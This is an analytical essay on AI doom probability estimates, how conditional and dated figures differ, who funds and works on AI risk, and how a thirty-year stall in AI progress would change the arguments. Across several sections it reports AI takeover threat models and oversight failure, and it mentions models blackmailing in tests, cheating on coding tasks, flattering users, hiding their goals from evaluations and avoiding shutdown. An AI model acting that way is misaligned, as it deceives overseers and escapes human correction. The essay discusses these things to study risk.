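# AI Doom Estimates and a Long Stall in AI Progress: the Argument, the Careers and Funding, and How Outsiders Should Read the Numbers

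## The argument, the estimates and the question about stakes

AI doom means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence. Some people think it likely enough that they spend their careers trying to prevent it, and others fund them. Suppose the most capable AI systems of December 2026 stay in use and on sale, but nobody builds a more capable one for thirty years. What would happen over that time to the argument for AI doom, and to the people who have built their work on it?

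The stall is hypothetical, and nothing in AI's present pace suggests that one is coming. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described great leaps within a year in autonomy, cyber capability and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, in roughly two to three years.

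### The argument in four steps

The argument for AI doom has long versions and short ones. In plain words it goes:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Sooner or later somebody will.
3. Its goals may not be ours.
4. If they are not, we could not then stop it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, condense these steps into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then identify four main ways humanity could survive, each of which would make one step fail. The science may prove too hard, which they call a technical plateau, or humanity may ban the research, which they call a cultural plateau. Powerful systems may have goals that lead them to leave people alone, which the field calls alignment. Or people may reliably catch and disable any system with the wrong goals, which is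 oversight.

Cappelen and colleagues raise problems for all four. They argue against a technical plateau by citing the predictable gains from more computing power and the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems. They add that even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough. A ban would require every competitor to hold back from something profitable. They think alignment is hard because AIs and people will compete for resources and because people plan to keep AIs under control, which gives the two sides a reason to fight. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and small risks accumulate. The importance of that accumulation depends on the time horizon, and theirs is a few thousand years. A risk of one in ten thousand each year comes to 0.3% over thirty years and about 26% over three thousand.

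The technical plateau that Cappelen and colleagues describe also differs from a thirty-year stall in its time horizon. On a plateau, extremely powerful AI never arrives, whereas after a thirty-year stall it could still arrive. They suggest that obstacles such as a shortage of training data may matter more over the next few decades than over the next millennia.

### Conditional and dated estimates

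P(doom) is a person's stated probability of AI doom. For years the term was insiders' shorthand. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls it "suddenly mainstream" and describes the practice as making up a number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives such numbers himself, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates probabilities like these is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

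A guess can still be an honest report of what someone expects if the listener knows what the guess is about, but often the listener doesn't. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that the term covers the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence appears. For a stall, the most important distinction is between conditional and dated estimates. A conditional estimate is the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligent AI. A dated estimate is the probability of doom by a given year, so it includes the chance that someone builds such AI by then.

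Take an invented researcher, Maria. She thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, the chance of doom is 20%. She also thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone builds it by 2040. Leaving other routes to doom aside, and supposing that doom would follow quickly if it came at all, her probability of doom by 2040 is

0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05,

or 5%. A newspaper that prints the 20% and a rival that prints the 5% have both quoted her correctly. If a third asks about 2100, by which year she puts the chance of superintelligence at 90%, she will answer 18%, and she has still not changed her mind about anything.

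Cappelen and colleagues multiply in the same way, with one factor for each of four ways of surviving. Each factor is the chance that one way fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each of the four a 50% chance of success gets a P(doom) of 6.25%. At 10% each the result is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The conditional estimate uses only the last two factors, so for the person with four 50% chances it is 25%. Multiplying also magnifies uncertainty. Someone who puts each chance between 5% and 25% gets a total anywhere from 32% to 81%. (The paper prints 24% for the lower end, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 32%.) The product is also too high if there is any way of surviving outside the four.

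Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and puts the risk above 95%, dislikes the term "p(doom)" too. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he asks for probabilities conditional on what people do about the danger. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* shows why that would help. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development, and its founder puts the risk at 40%. According to a note beside his figure, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His estimate therefore already includes a good chance that his campaign succeeds, and he would presumably give a much higher figure for a world that does not pause.

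### The range of public estimates

Published estimates of the probability of AI doom range from almost zero to almost one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and whose estimate is near one, with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for deep learning and whose estimate is near zero. Some of the estimates in between come with a condition or a date. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives Hinton's estimate with a span of three decades, and Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes one from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, that applies once human-level AI arrives. Other estimates are quoted without a condition or a date.

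| Person | Figure | Conditional or dated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, safety researcher | 99.99%, existential catastrophe | Dated in one version: a hundred years | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster who left OpenAI | about 80%, AI kills everyone | Not stated | Alexander |
| Geoffrey Irving, safety researcher | 50%, doom | Conditional on superintelligence | His own post, October 2026 |
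| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50%, doom | Conditional on human-level AI | Alexander |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20%, extinction | Dated: three decades | The Conversation |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | over 10%, extinction | Dated: ten years | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | effectively zero | Not stated | Field |

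Ranking these estimates would be a mistake, because the probability of doom if superintelligence is built can differ from the probability of doom within a decade. Someone who shared Irving's 50% but saw only a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2036 would report a ten-year figure of 12.5%, close to Hubinger's. Irving currently expects superintelligence so soon that the two probabilities must be nearly the same for him, which may be why people in the field have grown careless about saying which one they mean.

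Outsiders can also misstate the date. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific, which is somewhat fair because no data support it. She quotes his phrase "within the next decade", which counted from September 2026 means by 2036, but a few lines later she restates it as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

One person can also give several estimates. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in those ten years, by whatever route, at 46%. He asked readers to treat all of these numbers as having half a significant figure. Hinton has also given a higher estimate than his 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, quotes him in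 2024 as saying that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. He reaches the lower range after allowing for the views of others.

The views of famous people are not a representative sample of expert opinion. More than half of the 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey that Alexander cites gave doom at least a 10% chance, while three of the five experts The Conversation asked said AI poses no existential risk.

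### Who works on the risk

Several kinds of jobs depend on this risk. AI companies employ safety staff, including a team that Hubinger leads at Anthropic. Researchers at nonprofits work on many of the same problems. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found one such nonprofit, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, forecasters such as Kokotajlo publish scenarios of how fast AI will advance, and campaigners such as PauseAI try to stop that advance.

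Grantmakers fund much of this work. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, names Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly finances. Both men are also investors in Anthropic. Civil servants work on the risk too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a government statement in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

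How high the risk must be to justify this work depends on the kind of work. A campaign to halt AI is worth doing only if the risk is fairly high, because a halt would give up whatever good better AI might do, and hardly anyone would accept that loss to avert a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Someone known chiefly for predicting catastrophe, in a book or a forecast, also needs the danger to be large, or at least needs other people to go on thinking it is. The AI Security Institute's work depends less on the risk being high. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of cyber capabilities and other abilities that matter to security, and a government would want to know how well a model breaks into computer networks even if P(doom) were zero.

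A stall could affect some safety researchers more than others. Cappelen and colleagues think that if a technical plateau holds, researchers should turn to lesser harms, such as malfunctioning systems, misinformation, and people becoming less capable as they rely on machines. Safety staff at companies would find demand for some of this work, since customers want products that follow instructions. A theorist who works only on controlling superintelligence would have to change their research more.

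Even a small probability of extinction can be enough to justify work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. He has since set up an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman reasons that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This argument doesn't require a high P(doom), but it does require some confidence that the work lowers the risk, which is harder to get. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, was less worried than Tsimerman but joined the institute's advisory panel because, he explains, he does not know how worried he ought to be.

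Some people have an interest in low estimates. Alexander points out that LeCun, for example, runs an AI company. LeCun has made the same kind of charge against others. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May telling people to ignore chief executives who warn of mass job losses, because they have a "vested interest" in making their own products look powerful. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags a conflict of interest for anyone who leads or co-founded a company that builds frontier AI, but not for anyone whose salary depends on the danger being real. The flag is also a poor guide to a person's estimate, since Amodei and LeCun both run AI companies, but Amodei's estimate is 25% and LeCun's is practically zero.

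Motives became a public dispute in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ough quotes a researcher, Parker Thayer, who saw Coxon's posts as the start of a "well-funded PR operation". Alexander replied that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with them. While AI advances this fast, a person can give the same warning because of a good reason or a good salary, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. A stall would let them tell the difference. Does the argument for AI doom depend on AI continuing to improve? If the improvement stopped, who would lose money, work or standing, and how much? And should that possible loss change how an outsider reads those people's estimates today?

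## Which parts of the argument need AI to keep improving

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim with no date. The full thesis, which appears in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, covers any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Thirty years without a superintelligence would not refute the thesis, because it is only about what happens if somebody builds one. A stall that long would make the thesis less urgent, though, and might weaken other parts of the argument in more serious ways.

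### The four steps

Some steps in the argument would still hold if AI progress stalled. Others need AI to keep improving, either to hold at all or only to be urgent.

| Step | Does it need AI to keep improving? |
|---|---|
| People can build superintelligence | Independent |
| Sooner or later somebody will | Dependent only for its urgency, but dependent outright once it has a date |
| Its goals may not be ours | Independent |
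| If they are not, we could not then stop it | Independent, though the speed of later progress matters |

The first step rests on facts about brains and computers that no stall would change. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. He takes further comparisons from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which predates large language models. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through two billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. These comparisons leave plenty of room for machines more intelligent than humans, but they don't show how to build them, and a long stall might persuade people that building them is harder than they had thought.

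The part of the argument that a stall weakens is the claim that somebody will build superintelligence. The claim would be false if it meant by 2050, but it could still be true if it meant eventually. Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind, and a thirty-year delay is about one percent of that period.

Bostrom also supplied the usual argument about goals. His orthogonality thesis, which Carlsmith quotes, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. For example, a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Since the thesis is about which minds are possible, it does not depend on whether AI keeps improving. It also does not rule out a close link between intelligence and certain goals in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

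Yudkowsky and Soares add a claim about training to get from "its goals may not be ours" to "its goals will not be ours". They argue that nobody who watched evolution shape our ancestors would have predicted our taste for ice cream, and that developers are no better placed to predict what a trained AI will want once it has power. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think the comparison fails because evolution could adjust only genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They compare training to an upbringing instead, since a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend at interest will very probably think so too. The dispute is about training methods, so it could resume where it had stopped if today's methods were still in use after a stall. If new methods had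 replaced them, the thesis as Yudkowsky and Soares word it might no longer apply.

People's ability to stop a hostile superintelligence depends partly on how suddenly it arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between a "before", when AI is too weak to kill us, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They say engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it still cannot take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which people find problems and fix them. A comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes a "pretty huge range" of abilities at which AIs would beat human experts but could not take over by themselves.

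People who work on AI safety are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this point than the book's critics are. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of the book, says people in the field still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humanity would then go extinct.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of what his team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A stall would refute "soon". The report gives each premise its own probability, so it shows how much a stall would lower an estimate.

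He writes about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and all six premises have a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Needs AI to keep improving? |
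|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Yes |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | No |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | No |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | No, but speed matters |
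| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplied together, the six give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. That is a dated estimate. Leave out the 65%, and the other five come to 0.079, so the probability of catastrophe if such systems become feasible is about 8%.

Now take a reader who accepts everything in the table except the first figure. She expects a long stall and puts the chance that such systems become feasible by 2070 at 13%, a fifth of Carlsmith's 65%. Her dated estimate is

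0.13 × 0.079 ≈ 0.010,

or 1%. Her conditional estimate is still about 8%. She has cut the dated estimate by four-fifths without becoming any less afraid of the machines. The same would happen to someone who thought the other five figures far too low, as long as a later arrival would not change them. It might, since Carlsmith himself remarks that fifty years is a long time in which to make progress on controlling what AI systems want.

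The 8% estimate is conditional only on people being able to build such systems. If we also assume they have the incentives to do so, it rises to nearly 10%, which is closer to the chance of catastrophe if somebody does build them.

Carlsmith's systems also fall well short of superintelligence, because they have to beat the best humans only at some tasks. A reader could argue that the best systems of December 2026 already qualify. In that case the first premise is true, no stall can make it false, and the remaining question is whether systems no better than these could ever disempower everybody. Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that they could. A system that outperforms the best individual does not necessarily outperform the best organisations with the best technology. To improve itself, it might need computing power, data and slow real-world experiments. And by definition, no system makes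 itself more capable during a stall.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. He did not say which of the six figures had changed, but greater confidence that such systems would be feasible by 2070 cannot explain the whole increase. Even certainty on that point would have raised the total only to 7.9%, and the percentage point or two that he allows for scenarios outside the six premises would still leave it just short of 10%. He must therefore have come to think that such systems would pose a greater danger if they were feasible, whether or not he also came to expect them sooner.

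These figures are all uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be more like 4%. Other readers thought Carlsmith's method pushed the answer down. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when the harder task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith accepts that a long chain of premises can bias an estimate, but notes that a short chain can hide how many things have to go wrong.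 If his critics are right and the conditional estimate should be 50%, a stall would lower the dated estimate by more percentage points but by the same proportion.

### How much of the quarrel is about timing

If one person's estimate depends so much on the date, the date may also explain why different people's estimates are so far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, looked into these differences in April and May 2023, after AI experts and good general forecasters had disagreed in a 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, in which 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks working with 11 sceptics.

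Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. Their main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

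The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little even to these small changes. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought the groups together.

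They were much closer over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the human population falling by half, or average wellbeing below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

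(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns need not add up.)

Karger told Rodriguez that both groups are worried but "have strong disagreements about the timing of that concern". The figures only partly support him, because the last question covered more kinds of harm than the first as well as a longer period. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. On the wider set of outcomes by the same year it was less than 5 times as high, and over a thousand years it was 1.3 times as high. Measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing came from asking about more kinds of harm. A forecaster who expects AI to make people miserable some time before 3023 does not necessarily expect it to destroy them. In percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 with the wider set of harms, then fell to 10 with the longer period.

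Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use AI widely or might find it too expensive. One sceptic said he would judge the risk very differently for the three centuries after this one.

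So the sceptics' low figures did not come from expecting a stall. A stall would surprise both groups, but it would change the concerned group's forecasts more, since they put nearly all their probability before 2100. If corporate investment in AI fell by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, the median sceptic's estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Besides timing, the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The study included only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how much of the wider public dispute is about timing. It does suggest that part of the dispute is about timing and that a stall would not resolve the rest.

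### When a real danger can wait

Someone can fully accept that superintelligence would be dangerous if it were built and still spend this decade's money on something else. Whether to fund safety research now also depends on when superintelligence is likely to arrive, how much more the research can achieve now than later, and what else the money could buy.

Suppose a donor with $1 million is sure that nobody will build superintelligence before 2060. If the money earned 4% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $3.2 million in thirty years. Spending the money on research now is better only if each dollar does more than three times as much good as a dollar spent on research then. The donor could instead buy malaria nets that save lives this year.

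Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered this kind of objection in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the last year to begin, because nobody could know in advance how long the job would take.

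Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat ignorance of the date as a reason to act. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, points out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 without being able to say when the first one would be ready. Forecasters on Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. While forecasts keep moving earlier, waiting for a reliable date is a bad plan. Twenty years into a stall, the surprises would all have been about how slow progress was, and the donor could reasonably feel less urgency.

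A stall also makes AI less like an asteroid, because nobody would know what kind of AI would end the stall. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's size and path, so engineers know from the start what they have to deflect. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about alignment for years without foreseeing language models. Something similar could happen again. If researchers spent the 2030s learning to control the systems of 2026, and somebody built superintelligence on different principles in 2060, much of that research would be wasted.

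Russell's reply is still a good defence of some early work, especially work that takes a long time and doesn't depend on the AI's design, such as training researchers or negotiating ways to check who is building what. It is a weaker defence of spending as much during a stall as one would if superintelligence were three years away. But a low estimate doesn't always mean a low priority. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and the reader who expected a long stall also ended up with an estimate of 1%.

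### Dangers that need no better AI

A stall would leave existing AI systems in use, including by people who misuse them. Criminals could keep using AI to break into computer networks and defraud people, and governments could keep using it to watch their citizens. A stall would not reverse the leaps in cyber capability that Axios reported in September 2026.

People who doubt the argument for AI doom often take such dangers seriously. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users and cheating on tasks. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause a large drop in human wellbeing by 2100, compared with a median of 2% in the concerned group.

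These dangers could be terrible and still fall short of doom. Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact damage is $1 trillion, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he stresses that even this is far from the loss of all human power. To get that far, an AI would have to hide what it was doing or defeat the people trying to stop it. It would also need computers, money and either robots or willing humans. After a disaster, people would probably recall products, pass laws and change how they used AI. Carlsmith says that what matters in hacking is how an attack fares against the defences of its own time. In a stall, defenders could go on repairing their networks while the attackers' systems got no better, although the attackers would get better at using them.

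AI doom could still come without better AI, because people can give the same systems more power by putting them in charge of more things. That is how the human-level AIs that worry Cappelen and colleagues could become dangerous. Carlsmith thinks automated factories, power grids and weapons would be easier for an AI to seize than ones that need human workers. Thirty years is long enough to automate a great deal, but people would also have decades of experience with the systems they were trusting, and could change their minds at any point before it was too late. This argument differs from the four-step one, which depends on AI that far exceeds us.

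### What would count as evidence against it

Thirty years without superintelligence would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, so the argument may look unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a version of this charge. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay opens by noting that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals, but the theory makes no testable predictions about any of the many AIs developers have already trained. They are right not to focus on the missing date, because a claim about what would happen can be sound without specifying when. A stall would, however, refute a prediction of superintelligence by 2030.

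Barnett and colleagues observe that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because developers keep training AI systems until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, forum user S.K. defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying.

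Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by existing models as support for their theory, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. S.K.'s reply implies that good behaviour hardly counts against it. These positions are consistent, up to a point. Suppose a model with dangerous goals would behave well in 95% of tests and a safe model in 99%. One failure multiplies the odds of dangerous goals by five, since 5% is five times 1%, while one success barely changes them. But successes add up, and a hundred independent ones would cut the odds to about a sixtieth of what they were. Test results may not be independent, though, because a model that hides its goals in one test will probably hide them in the next. That is a good reason to want tests that a model cannot recognise or methods that show its goals directly, but the results of existing tests should still count.

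Rosenberg and colleagues asked a group of people who fear AI doom how they would revise their doom estimates for 2100 if certain things happened by 2030. The group's median estimate at the time was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Estimate if it does |
|---|---|---|
| A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have thought carefully about it accept | 5% | 2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% |
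| A capable language model that never describes violence, with robust theory to show that it never will | 10% | 8% |

These are large changes in the concerned group's view of how dangerous AI would be, so the charge that nothing could count against the claim is false for them. Their tests are less impressive because the group would choose the experts who decide whether the alignment problem has a solution, and it already trusts the judgement of the five researchers, who include Soares. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all in response to either event.

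Both groups would revise their estimates based on a more concrete question, whether an independent evaluator finds by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If not, the concerned group would worry less, on the grounds that AI had improved for years without acquiring those abilities. That reasoning would fail in a stall, because AI would not have improved during those years.

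Other tests would keep their value during a stall. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the signs they named into 75 questions. The superforecasters mostly looked for concrete harms, while the experts were more interested in whether anyone had aligned an advanced system. One of the experts' questions is whether, by 2070, a system with high ability in programming and across many subjects will pass the best available alignment tests and be judged aligned by surveyed experts. Researchers could work on that throughout a stall, using existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer that no success before the gap guarantees success after it. If they gave that answer to every possible result, no test could count against their argument, and Barnett and colleagues' criticism of them would be right.

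## How a stall should change the estimates

A long stall should lower most estimates of the chance of AI doom by a given date, but how much depends on why AI stopped improving. If thousands of well-funded researchers spent thirty years trying to build better AI and failed, superintelligence would look much harder to build than many people now think. A stall caused by a treaty wouldn't show how hard it is, because the researchers would have stopped trying.

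### Four kinds of slowdown

"AI slowing down" can mean any of four things, and only one of them, a technical stall, is strong evidence about how far away superintelligence is.

| Kind | What happens | What it suggests about the distance to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | AI companies lose much of their market value or revenue | Little, unless AI has disappointed its users |
| Slower progress | New models still improve, but by less each year | Probably a later arrival |
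| Technical stall | Researchers keep trying, with enough money and chips, and get nowhere | The methods were further away than people thought |
| Halt | Laws or treaties stop the work | Almost nothing |

A crash is mostly evidence about profits. A company can lose money on a technology that works well if competitors force prices down, and share prices can fall because of interest rates or a crisis in Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But Yarrow Bouchard argued that a crash would be a strong sign that people in effective altruism, herself aside, had been too optimistic about what AI could do. She wrote *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* for them in December 2025, and asked them to keep it until the bubble burst.

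A commenter in the same thread says investors are betting on ordinary gains, such as office workers getting through their spreadsheets faster, rather than on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. The commenter still thinks a crash would be evidence that AGI is not close, and compares AI with chess. A computer that played chess badly would be strong evidence that AGI was not close, although one that plays well is only weak evidence that it is. Similarly, AI that cannot even help with spreadsheets is unlikely to be about to do everything else. This is a good argument, but it applies only if shares fall because customers find AI useless.

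What slower progress means depends on its cause. New power stations will help if developers cannot get enough electricity, but they will help much less if each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller gain than the one before.

A halt would show that rival governments can give up something valuable and check that the others have done the same. Anyone who feared doom because they thought this was impossible should lower their estimate somewhat. But superintelligence could be as close at the end of the halt as it was at the beginning.

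A real stall would probably have several causes. After a crash, for instance, laboratories might have too little money to try their best ideas, so a few years of poor results would be weaker evidence than they seemed.

### How likely a slowdown looks

The best reason to expect slower progress is that spending on AI cannot keep growing as fast as it has. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, had been growing about fourfold a year by 2024. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an analysis published that year by the research institute Epoch AI, found that developers could probably keep this up until 2030. The largest training run would then take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably needed. The analysis estimated four limits on the largest run possible in 2030.

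| Limit | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity, for a run spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Electricity is likely to run short first, followed by chips. If the trend continues, a training run in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, a little over 1% of average US power generation in 2023. Epoch AI expected such a run to use 5,000 times as much computation as the one that trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, but only about 200 times as much power, because chips would be more efficient, arithmetic less precise and training runs longer. The analysis left open whether investors would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI later projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would cost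 $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster who puts the chance of doom at about 80%, made a similar point about money in a debate. The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million, and over the next five years the cost rose about 300-fold. Another 300-fold rise would make a single run cost about $500 billion in 2030, more than he thinks the technology companies could afford. So if AI has not transformed the economy by the end of the decade, he expects progress to taper off and AGI to be much further away.

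These are limits on growth, so computing power could keep increasing after 2030, only more slowly, and researchers could still find better ways to use it. That would slow progress, but thirty years without any improvement would require much more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth will probably continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a change of pace include nervous investors, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy, but also the automation of AI research, which would speed progress up.

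The evidence from late 2026 points towards faster progress, or at least steady progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

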